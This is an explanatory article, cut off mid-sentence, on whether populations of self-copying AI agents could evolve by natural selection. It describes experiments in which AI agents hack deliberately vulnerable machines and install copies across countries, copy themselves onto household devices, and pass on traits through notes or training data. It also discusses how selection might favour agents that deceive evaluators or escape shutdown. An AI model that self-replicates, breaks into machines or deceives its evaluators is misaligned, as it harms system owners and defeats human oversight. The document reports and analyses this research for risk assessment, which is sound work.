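# Variation and selection in self-copying AI populations

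## The claim and the conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which traits become more common in a population because the individuals that carry them leave more descendants than others. Biologists developed the idea to explain plants and animals, but it can also apply to things that aren't alive. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It can have descendants too, because a person, another program or the agent itself can start a second agent from the same files. Researchers have therefore asked whether populations of agents could evolve, and whether they would then become better at surviving and spreading without any person or machine intending it.

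The claim has four steps. Copies of an agent differ from one another. Some of these differences pass to the next copies. Some of these inherited differences affect how long a copy keeps running or how many further copies are made from it. The kinds of agent that last and spread therefore make up a growing share of the population. None of these steps requires a designer, and the population can change even if each agent stays the same from start to shutdown.

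### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a *model*, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. The predictions depend on a list of numbers called the model's *weights*. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to make wrong predictions rarer. Even Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained models, has about 600 million weights, stored in an ordinary file that a computer can copy without error. A model is *open-weight* if its developer has published this file for anyone to download and run. A *fine-tune* is a model made by training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, which alters its weights and somewhat changes its behaviour.

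A model's *prompt* is the text it receives. In an agent, part of the prompt stays the same from task to task, such as a description of the agent's role, rules about what it may do, and notes from earlier work. These *instruction files* are plain text, and two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently because their files differ. A model only produces text, so an agent also needs a *scaffold*, the software that turns the text into action. The scaffold passes a line of the model's output to a command window or a web browser, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats.

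A *copy* is a running instance of an agent, started from an earlier instance. A *variant* is a group of copies that share a heritable difference from the rest, and a *lineage* is a copy and all its descendants.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three hold. He later loosened the heredity condition to require only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

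Lewontin, a geneticist, deliberately left genes out of the list of conditions because cultural inheritance would also work. Individuals don't have to compete for scarce resources either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, selection is already happening. He could also point to a case without organisms. The biochemist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had put RNA, a chain molecule that carries genetic information, into a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and under some conditions the mutants copied faster and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying, and it had an advantage only when that chemical was present, doubling every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

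A made-up example shows the conditions at work on software. A company runs three copies of a bookkeeping agent on rented servers, with the same weights and the same scaffold. One line of the instruction file differs:

- Copy A may spend nothing until a person approves it.
- Copy B may spend money on whatever tools the task calls for.
- Copy C must pay the server rent before it buys anything else.

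The hosting firm switches off any agent whose rent is overdue. At the end of each month, the company's software duplicates every copy still running, including its instruction file. Suppose that each month late approvals cause half of the A copies to be shut down, a quarter of the B copies run out of money, and all the C copies survive. Each A copy then becomes 1 copy a month on average, each B copy 1.5 and each C copy 2. After six months the expected numbers are 1, about 11 and 64, and C has grown from a third of the population to 84 per cent, even though nobody chose it and the line about rent has nothing to do with spreading.

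Natural selection would not occur if any one of the conditions were missing. If all three copies had carried the same line, there would be no variation to select from. If the line had existed only in each agent's current conversation, and the company started every new copy from a standard file, new copies would not inherit it. The original C would keep paying its rent, but its duplicates would be ordinary agents, and C's share would shrink as the population grew. If the company paid every agent's rent centrally, the copies would still differ and pass on their differences, but those differences would not affect how many copies each variant left. Each variant would stay at about a third of the population, apart from chance fluctuations.

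### Godfrey-Smith's more careful wording

Lewontin's conditions, read literally, can hold even when luck determines which copies survive. Suppose the company pays all the rent, and a fire in a data centre destroys the A and B copies. The copies varied, the variation was heritable, and C left more descendants, so all three conditions hold, but the spending rule did not cause this result. Biologists call this *drift*, a change in the make-up of a population through chance survival.

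The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith closed the gap by adding a causal requirement. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) defines evolution by natural selection as change in a population that occurs because its members vary, the variation causes them to reproduce at different rates, and their offspring inherit it. The causal requirement also separates useful traits from traits that merely accompany them. If the C copies happened to sign their messages "Cheers", the greeting would spread exactly as fast as the rule about rent without contributing to that spread. The fact that a habit has become common among agents therefore does not alone show that it helped them spread.

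He also wrote of "rates" because agents that leave the same number of copies per generation can still multiply at different speeds. Suppose two kinds of agent each leave two copies, one kind every day and the other every second day. After six days, a single agent of the faster kind has 64 descendants, and one of the slower kind has eight.

A population may stay the same even when some of its members have a real reproductive advantage. In his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith gives a case with four individuals, two large and two small. The large ones leave more offspring, but one of those offspring is small, so the new generation again has two of each. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, including that offspring tend to resemble their parents, but a bias in inheritance towards small size cancels the large individuals' advantage. Something similar could happen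 to the bookkeeping agents if each new copy had to restate its instructions in its own words and the rule about rent tended to get weaker each time.

Godfrey-Smith's definition does not require random variation or selection by nature, though readers often expect it to. An agent's intelligent guess at a better instruction can supply variation just as a copying error can, although natural selection then explains less of the outcome. The definition does require reproduction. If the company only deleted the copies that overspent and never started new ones, the mix of copies would change. He would call this culling, which is part of natural selection but not sufficient for it.

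### Replicators, and how the idea reached AI

A *replicator* is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often it gets copied. The biologist Richard Dawkins made the term famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where genes are the replicators and bodies are the vehicles that carry them. The philosopher David Hull later proposed the word "interactor" for the other role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that an interactor interacts with its environment as a single unit, and that this causes some replicators to be passed on more often than others. The division fits agents fairly well. The instruction file on disk is the replicator, and the running agent, which earns or loses the rent, is the interactor.

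Godfrey-Smith thinks that evolution does not need replicators in any strict sense, because offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. An agent that writes new instructions for its successor copies nothing exactly, but its lineage can still evolve if the successor meets this condition. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a model that duplicates its own weight file replicates but cannot evolve, because no variation arises. This is true of a lineage descended from one file, but a population that began with several different files would still change until the best spreader had crowded out the others, and would then stop.

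Hintze also built a less exact copier, a short program called the "genome" that trains a small language model to reproduce the program's own text. The model's copying errors become mutations. In the version without comments, every mutation was fatal. One garbled the name under which the program saved the new model, so the surrounding software could not find it. Hintze then added comments, lines that the computer copies but never executes, and in one offspring "ever" in a comment became "evs." All 20 of its children had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children. Selection needs differences that are inherited and that affect reproduction. The fatal mutations left no descendants to inherit them, and the change to the comment was inherited but had no effect on reproduction.

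Lewontin wrote that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and Dawkins popularised the point with his idea of replicators. In a 1991 essay, J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin suggested that control over the evolution of artificial organisms might pass from humans to the organisms themselves. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, treat that essay as a forerunner of their own work. Hendrycks (2023) brought the idea into the debate on AI risk in earnest with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which applied Lewontin's conditions to AI agents and concluded that selection would favour selfish ones. In April 2026 the journal PNAS published a similar warning, *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered that they overstated how close the danger was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) calls for immediate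 regulation but concedes that self-copying by AI systems is not yet a consequence of evolution.

### Selection, self-modification and training

People use "evolution" loosely for almost any way in which AI systems get better, and three quite different processes end up under the word.

Selection changes a population of copies according to which ones keep running and which ones produce more copies. It cannot start with a single agent that never produces a copy.

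In deliberate self-modification, one agent changes its own instructions, scaffold or weights to become more capable. This needs no population, and the agent uses its own forecast or test to decide whether to keep a change. Lo and Zhao's model shows how much the results can differ from those of natural selection. Their "agent-directed" agents generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation measures the wrong thing, generating more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection in the same model acts on realised outcomes and can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

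Training by a developer is a different process, in which the developer picks the objective and a procedure adjusts the weights of one model to meet it. Godfrey-Smith's textbook notes that in learning by trial and error, a successful behaviour does not itself produce more behaviours. Something in the brain registers the good result and generates similar behaviour later, and in training the developer's procedure does this. The distinction between training and selection is less clear when developers produce many versions of a prompt or a whole model, test them, and build the next batch from the winners. This meets the conditions for selection, and Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls it domesticated evolution because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage.

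Self-modification and selection can also interact. Suppose a bookkeeping agent rewrites its instruction file to make fewer errors, and the new wording also happens to get the rent paid on time. Selection would then spread the new wording because it gets the rent paid, which was not why the agent rewrote the file. A company that forbade its agents to rewrite themselves would stop the self-modification, but selection could continue among copies whose files differed because employees had edited them.

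### Fitness and capability

The *fitness* of a variant is the expected number of surviving copies it leaves per generation. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, so an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has a fitness of five. The definition does not include health, strength or quality, which the everyday word suggests.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the simple version that Harris proves, each type has a fixed fitness and copying is exact, so selection raises average fitness until only the fittest of the original types remain. If offspring differ from their parents, this is no longer guaranteed, because new variants may be less fit. Harris's extreme case is a chain of programs in which each designs exactly one successor. There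 is never more than one type to select from, so fitness can fall to zero.

Whether capability rises along with fitness depends on what keeps copies running in their environment. Copy C is no better at bookkeeping than copy A. If the company duplicated only agents whose accounts passed an audit, selection would start to favor skill. If it duplicated the cheapest agents, a less able one might well come to outnumber the rest. Spiegelman's resistant RNA likewise had an advantage only while the chemical was in the tube.

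Hendrycks notes that an AI product spreads more easily if people find it useful, even if it only appears useful. In Harris's mathematical model of the same worry, humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that allocation is the program's fitness. If real usefulness and deceiving the evaluators each add to fitness separately, evolution selects for both. The result assumes, for simplicity, that the AIs do not communicate or adapt their designs to what humans do. But it does not require any program to aim to spread, and a test of ability alone would not reveal whether a program gained its descendants through usefulness or deception. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore ask regulators to assess whether an agent system can evolve, as well as whether its model is capable.

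## What copies inherit

The line about rent could spread among the bookkeeping agents only because each copy inherited it. Agents can differ widely in how much they pass on. Some copy only their instruction files and pay a company for access to a model over the internet. Others also copy an altered scaffold. Agents that copy the model's weights too can run without the company.

| | Instruction files only | Altered scaffold as well | Model weights as well |
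|---|---|---|---|
| What the parent copies | Role, rules, stored notes | Also changed program code | Also the weights and the software that runs them |
| Size | About 50 KB | Up to tens of megabytes | From a few gigabytes to about 1 TB |
| What the copy depends on | A server, a public scaffold, a model provider, money | A server, a model provider, money | A machine, or several, with enough memory and processing power |
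| What can differ between copies | Aims, rules, habits, memories, choice of model | Also tools, handling of errors, method of copying | Also the model's abilities and inclinations, if someone trains it further |
| What stays fixed | The scaffold and the abilities of the rented model | The abilities of the rented model | The weights, until someone trains them |

### Copying the instruction files

OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold that became popular in early 2026. To copy itself, an OpenClaw agent only needs to copy the files that make it different from other OpenClaw agents, which come to about 50 KB, or some 8,000 words. It doesn't need to copy the scaffold, which anyone can download, or the model, which runs on its provider's computers. If an owner gives her agent access to her account with a hosting firm and tells it to copy itself, the agent can rent a server, download OpenClaw, upload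 its own files and start the program. The new agent has the same role, rules and memories as the original.

A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 1 TB, 20 million times as much as the instruction files. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would send the instruction files in 0.04 seconds and the weights in a little over nine days. Data centres have much faster connections, but the receiving machine still needs expensive chips to run the weights and enough storage to hold them.

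An agent of modest ability can copy only 50 KB of files, so populations of such agents could appear well before agents that can copy a large model. Each copy also takes few resources to make, so there could be many of them. Both the owner and the agent can easily edit the files, and most edits leave the agent working. In one version of Hintze's self-copying program, by contrast, every mutation was fatal. Agents can also mix their files, so that a new copy gets its rules from one agent and its notes from another.

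The model limits what selection among instruction files can achieve. Selection can find wording that helps the model perform better, such as a reminder to check the bank balance before buying anything. It can also favour agents more inclined to spread, for instance because their files tell them to start a copy whenever they have money to spare. But if the model is poor at planning, selection among files can only find workarounds, such as written lists, and can't improve the model's own planning ability.

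The limit can change, because the agent's files may specify which model it uses. An agent that switches to a stronger model will gain abilities, and its descendants will inherit the switch, but those abilities come from the developer that trained the model. If the provider changes or withdraws a model, every agent that rents it changes or stops at once, whatever its files contain.

Like computer viruses, agents that copy only their instruction files are small and need somebody else's machine. But a conventional virus can do only what its programmer wrote, whereas an agent can look for another way when something blocks it. Memes, the ideas and phrases that people pick up from one another, need people to repeat them, and so do the persona texts that some chatbot users pass around. A model that copies its own weights can solve problems without human help, but it has to move a huge file and find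 a suitable machine. Copying only the instruction files avoids both difficulties, and the agent can still call on a capable model.

Self-copying agents depend on other organisations. The hosting firm can switch off the server, the model provider can refuse the requests, and a bank can stop the payments. Shutting down every copy could still be hard if the agents used open-weight models and hosts that didn't cooperate. The likely harm resembles that of computer viruses, such as scams, spam and stolen computing time, rather than a threat to civilisation. Viruses can also be hard to eliminate. In 2021 law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the malicious program Emotet, but within a year it was spreading again.

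### Copying the scaffold

If an agent changes its scaffold but its copy downloads the public version, the copy does not inherit the change. Suppose someone changes a bookkeeping agent's software so that it retries a failed payment the next day. The change may well keep the agent running, but it can spread only if the agent copies the code along with its instructions.

Including the scaffold's code adds little to the size of a copy. OpenClaw's public code has about 8,000 files and 4.7 million words, perhaps 30 MB of text, and an agent only needs to send the files that differ. Copies can then vary in their tools, in how long they keep old notes, and in how often they retry a task before giving up. They can also differ in how they make copies. If a scaffold includes the parent's notes, each new agent benefits from earlier experience; otherwise, it inherits only the rules. Changes in code can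 therefore alter how closely offspring resemble their parents, and this resemblance is one of Lewontin's conditions.

A model will usually understand an instruction with a spelling mistake in it, but a spelling mistake in a program can stop the program from starting. Random changes to a scaffold would therefore be more likely than random changes to written instructions to leave a copy with no descendants. Careful changes by a programmer or a capable agent would fail less often, but they would not change the rented model either.

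### Copying the weights

An agent that carries its model with it doesn't depend on a provider that could cut it off. It still needs hardware and the model's weights, and the weights are easy to get only for open-weight models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, so an agent that runs on one of those models can't pass the weights to its copies unless it steals them first.

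The weights are by far the largest thing an agent can inherit, but, as Hintze argued, duplicating them does not make copies differ. The weights vary only if someone, perhaps the agent itself, trains the model further, which takes more computing power than running it. Selection could then act on the model's abilities, and the limit that a rented model imposes would no longer apply. Until then, the descendants of an agent that copies its own weights would differ only in the same small files that vary among agents that rent their model.

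### Early tests of copying

*Self-replication* in this research means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine or elsewhere on the same one. An early test at Fudan University used two open-weight models. Meta's model made a running copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent, but only on a separate file system. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the test, found gaps in the statistics.

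In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a broader set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues. *RepliBench* divides replication into obtaining resources such as computing power, obtaining model weights, installing a copy on another machine, and keeping it running there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions were used.

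Those scores count a task as solved if any of a model's ten attempts works, so an agent that succeeded once in every fourteen attempts would score just over 50 per cent. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that many firms require and to keep a copy running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

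AISI also warned that success on the separate tasks did not guarantee success on the whole sequence. In one task, called "recursive replication", an agent had to place copies of itself across a network, and the researchers checked whether a copy could repeat the job. The researchers were measuring what one agent could do. They did not set up a population in which some versions might displace others, so the tasks did not test evolution.

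*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI figures in which models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously during its evaluations.

### Palisade Research's chain of copies

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tested the whole sequence. An agent had to break into another machine that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, then install a working model there along with the scaffold and the prompt. They counted a run as a success if the new model answered requests. The results for the first target machine were as follows.

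| Model directing the copying | Weights it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |
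| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals, which are the right ones for judging ability. The last column matters more for evolution, because a model that refuses leaves no copy.

The highest figure in the table, 81 per cent, is for installing another model's weights, which is not really self-replication. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. An agent set up by Claude Opus 4.6 would run on Qwen, so it would not inherit Claude's skill at copying and would make further copies at Qwen's much lower rate.

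The Qwen models did pass on their own weights, and Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could keep copying themselves. In the most complete trial, they gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India, all without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have gone on. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an average of about 50 minutes per step. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes across their experiments.

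When the researchers used the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and restarted the agent themselves at each stage of the chain, it succeeded in 9 per cent of runs without refusals on the second machine and 6 per cent on the third. When the agents had to start the next copy themselves, 2 of 32 runs with that model produced a working copy. These rates don't show that copies get worse with each generation, because every stage had a different target and the weights were the same throughout.

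The copies did differ in other ways. Agents put the software in different places, wrote different start-up scripts and moved the files by different methods. Although nobody had suggested it, some agents downloaded the roughly 119 GB of weights for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from Hugging Face, a public website for models, instead of sending them from the first machine. Such differences could matter for selection if later copies inherited them and some set-ups led to more copies than others. Air and colleagues did not test either condition. Their long chain also had no competition, because each agent made one successor, as in Harris's chain of self-designing programs.

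The prompt could also have varied, though each agent in the long chain passed it on unchanged. It contained the order to replicate, so the agents tried to spread because of text they inherited, using abilities that came from the weights. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of the prompt and found that whether a Qwen model refused depended partly on the wording. In a population with mixed prompts, a wording that models refused less often could leave more copies. But the researchers chose the wording for each run and never let the versions compete.

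Outside experts mostly questioned how far the result applies to real networks. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert O'Reilly pointed out that malicious programs have copied themselves for decades and that the researchers had planted the weaknesses in their machines. He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had gotten a language model to copy itself outside a laboratory. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents escaping by themselves.

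Air and colleagues accept much of this. Their targets lacked the defences of real systems, and the prompt named the machine to attack, so the agent did not have to search for one. They think the main obstacle to such copying in the wild is probably finding poorly protected machines with suitable chips.

### Anthropic's household devices

Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked at whether agents could do without such chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which the company published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned that small models might be only months away from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and ovens. They expect such a population to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central machine.

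Anthropic's warning about self-replicating AI draws on several separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. In another, researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is somewhat shorter than an average word, so a 300-word page would take about 17 minutes.

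The spreading test used a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the full cycle, and it reached all eight machines in 4 of 5 trials. Because the machines required no login, Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit for real devices. GLM-5.2 was too big for the machines, so it directed the copying from a separate server and the devices received a smaller model, as Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) points out in a hostile commentary. The model that spread was therefore different from the one that did the copying, as with Claude and Qwen in Palisade's tests.

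Critics objected to these simplifications. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, called the work interesting engineering but not yet evidence that AI worms (programs that spread from machine to machine unaided) are spreading in the real world. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the post more favourably, as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

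Kurtzer and Shwartz-Ziv are right that the experiments did not demonstrate self-replication on the household devices, because Anthropic had no model that could both run on them and direct the whole process. But the warning is a forecast that depends on how fast small models improve. Zhou and Freeman estimate that if the past rate continues, a model small enough for such devices will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this estimate rough. Even if it proves right, the model would still have to cope with devices that do ask for a login.

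Copying on such hardware would take far longer than in Palisade's tests. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get running and the larger took 71 to 150. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts Kimwolf, a network of hijacked Android devices, at more than 1.8 million machines. Anthropic estimates, according to the Centrum.cz article, that a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. Their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, so even a very large population could get little done in a day.

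The network test measured only copying, but Anthropic also studied inheritance. Agents running Qwen3.5-9B left notes for their successors on how to get a model working on a device, and the successors read them before trying. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation, while Centrum.cz gives the later rate as 61 to 84 per cent. The weights did not change, so the improvement came from the notes.

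Digital Trends compares this inheritance of notes with the ideas of Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives. The comparison is a good one, and it helps explain why the result is not yet natural selection. The notes were heritable, could differ between lineages, and affected whether an agent succeeded. But an agent can learn from its predecessor's notes even if every lineage leaves the same number of copies. To test for selection, researchers would have to let lineages with different notes compete for the same devices and count how many each lineage held.

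## Where heritable differences come from

The four machines in Palisade's longest chain of copies ended up with exactly the same 27 billion weights. Exact copies are normal for computers, because software that moves a large file usually compares a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, at both ends and sends the file again if the two differ. Spiegelman's RNA varied because of copying errors, but a thousand exact duplicates of one agent would give selection nothing to act on, so the differences between agents have to come from something other than copying errors.

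### Differences that end with the copy

Copies with identical files can still behave differently. A model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies of a bookkeeping agent can therefore handle the same invoice in different ways. Their experiences also differ, since one copy's clients may pay promptly while the other's pay late. Such differences may well decide which copy survives, but a duplicate of the surviving copy does not inherit them, because it starts from the same files as every other duplicate.

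A difference becomes heritable once someone or something writes it into a file that the next copy receives. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' software wiped each agent's conversation after every session. The agent began the next session with only its files, mainly a memory file and a second file whose text went into its prompt, so it lost anything it hadn't saved. If a bookkeeping agent finds that the hosting firm's payment page fails on Sundays and saves a note about it, its next copy will have the note too.

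### How files and weights change

The most common source of heritable change is probably editing. Owners correct the instructions, and agents add notes to their memory files as they work. Two copies of the same agent may therefore have different files within hours, though few of these differences will affect how many copies each one leaves.

Files also change when a model condenses them. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds often have it summarise old notes, and summaries leave things out. After several summaries, an owner's instruction to "never pay an invoice above £500 without asking me" might become "check large invoices", without anyone having decided to loosen the rule.

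When a provider replaces a model for all its customers, the change may expose existing variation among the agents that rent it, because two wordings that worked equally well on the old model can work unequally well on the new one. It creates no new variation among them. The model also affects how faithfully an agent keeps its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was reluctant to overwrite the file that defined it, whereas Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace the whole file with text sent by another agent. An agent that switches models may therefore change its lineage's mutation rate along with its abilities.

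People add variation by *forking* a project, which means copying its public code and developing the copy separately. OpenClaw had about 51,000 forks in early 2026, though many forks never diverge from the original. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and every copy of the fine-tuned model inherits the changes exactly. Developers can also *merge* two fine-tunes of the same model. The simplest method is to average each pair of corresponding weights. The merged model has two parents, as an animal does, and often keeps some of each parent's skills.

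Agents can also take code or notes from agents that are not their ancestors. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated strain. If one lineage has a good way to recover failed payments and another has found a cheap host, agents in each can copy the other's file in a second instead of making the discovery themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss how AI systems could acquire ready-made functions.

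### What happens to text that models rewrite

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured how repeated rewriting changes a text. A model received a human-written text and passed its own version to a fresh instance of the same model, and so on, forming a chain of 50 steps. The researchers used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains, and scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

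Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its starting score, to measure how much of the original survived. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences between the starting texts had lasted in full, while a slope of 0 would mean that all the chains had ended at the same score, wherever they began. They call the point towards which chains converge an *attractor*, and its strength is one minus the slope. Biologists estimate heritability in much the same way, from the slope of a line that relates offspring to their parents, so a strong attractor means weak heredity over 50 generations.

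Every combination of model, instruction and property showed some attraction. It was strongest when the models had to continue the text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. Toxicity fell to nearly zero within a few steps, while rephrasing left the spread of positivity largely unchanged. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Small losses add up over such a chain. If each rewriting kept 95 per cent of the difference between two texts, only 8 per cent would be left after 50 rewritings.

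The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a score for length or toxicity can't show whether a particular rule has survived. The experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues is closer to agents, because it used agents that passed beliefs and goals to one another over as many as ten steps and had to keep them in files. Many texts kept spreading after their original message had gone. Several steps later, one that promoted American dominance had become a document about the processor and operating system of the agents' own machines. Each agent reworded the message, which also blended with the helpful character already described in the host's files. The texts that lasted best included an instruction to reproduce them word for word.

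Rewriting therefore supplies new versions without extra effort, and some of them still spread. But it also gradually removes whatever made a version successful, and these changes go in a consistent direction. In Godfrey-Smith's example of large and small individuals, this kind of bias in inheritance cancelled a real reproductive advantage.

### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model without receiving its weights or any text that mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues rows of numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything besides numbers. A "student", the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining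 answers. The student is then more likely than before to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extends the finding beyond numbers, reporting such transfer in all eight of its new training tasks.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly alters the digits it picks. A student that learns to pick the same digits acquires a similar shift, and with it the fondness for cats. The researchers could largely predict which traits would pass on by adding the shift directly to an untrained model. For four of the 16 animals they tried on Qwen, including rabbits and frogs, neither adding the shift nor training on the numbers ever produced the preference. Different models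 represent the same trait with different directions, which would explain why the transfer usually fails unless teacher and student started as the same model.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained only on numbers that its predecessor had produced. The three original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The untrained model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. The trait was clearly heritable, but the figures probably overstate how strongly it was inherited, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for the unusually large share of their output that passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent among eight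 teachers that differed only in their random seed.

The trait could also persist without appearing in a model's output. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing text that had opened every training example, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but a measurement of the models' internal activity still detected the shift. Selection could not act on the trait while it had no effect on output, but the trait could reappear in a descendant that ran with the original prompt. Traits can also change in transmission. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 colour preferences and found that a student may acquire a preference similar but not identical to its teacher's.

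Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. Most experiments with open-weight models have used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect vanished. It also depended on the system prompt. In their best run with Qwen's usual prompt, students of a teacher that preferred wolves named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 12.9 per cent without it, against 8.9 per cent before training. These results don't settle whether the effect is robust in commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them. In any case, the effect requires training one model on another's output, which developers do routinely but an agent that copies only its instruction files does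 not.

### How much error selection can tolerate

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a long message. He was writing about the first genetic molecules, but the argument applies to any list of items. If the fittest version of an instruction file has L instructions, and copying garbles each one independently with probability u, then all L are copied correctly with probability (1 − u)^L.

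Now let every altered file leave one copy per generation, and let the fittest file leave σ copies. Of these, σ(1 − u)^L are intact on average. If that number is below 1, the intact files multiply more slowly than the altered ones and dwindle away, although they are fitter, because too many of their offspring are damaged. The fittest version persists only if

σ(1 − u)^L > 1.

This limit is the *error threshold*. With 50 instructions, each garbled 2 per cent of the time, 36 per cent of copies are intact (0.98^50 = 0.36), so the fittest version needs an advantage of more than about 2.7-fold. Even with a threefold advantage, intact files would level off at about 5 per cent of the population. The requirement rises steeply with length:

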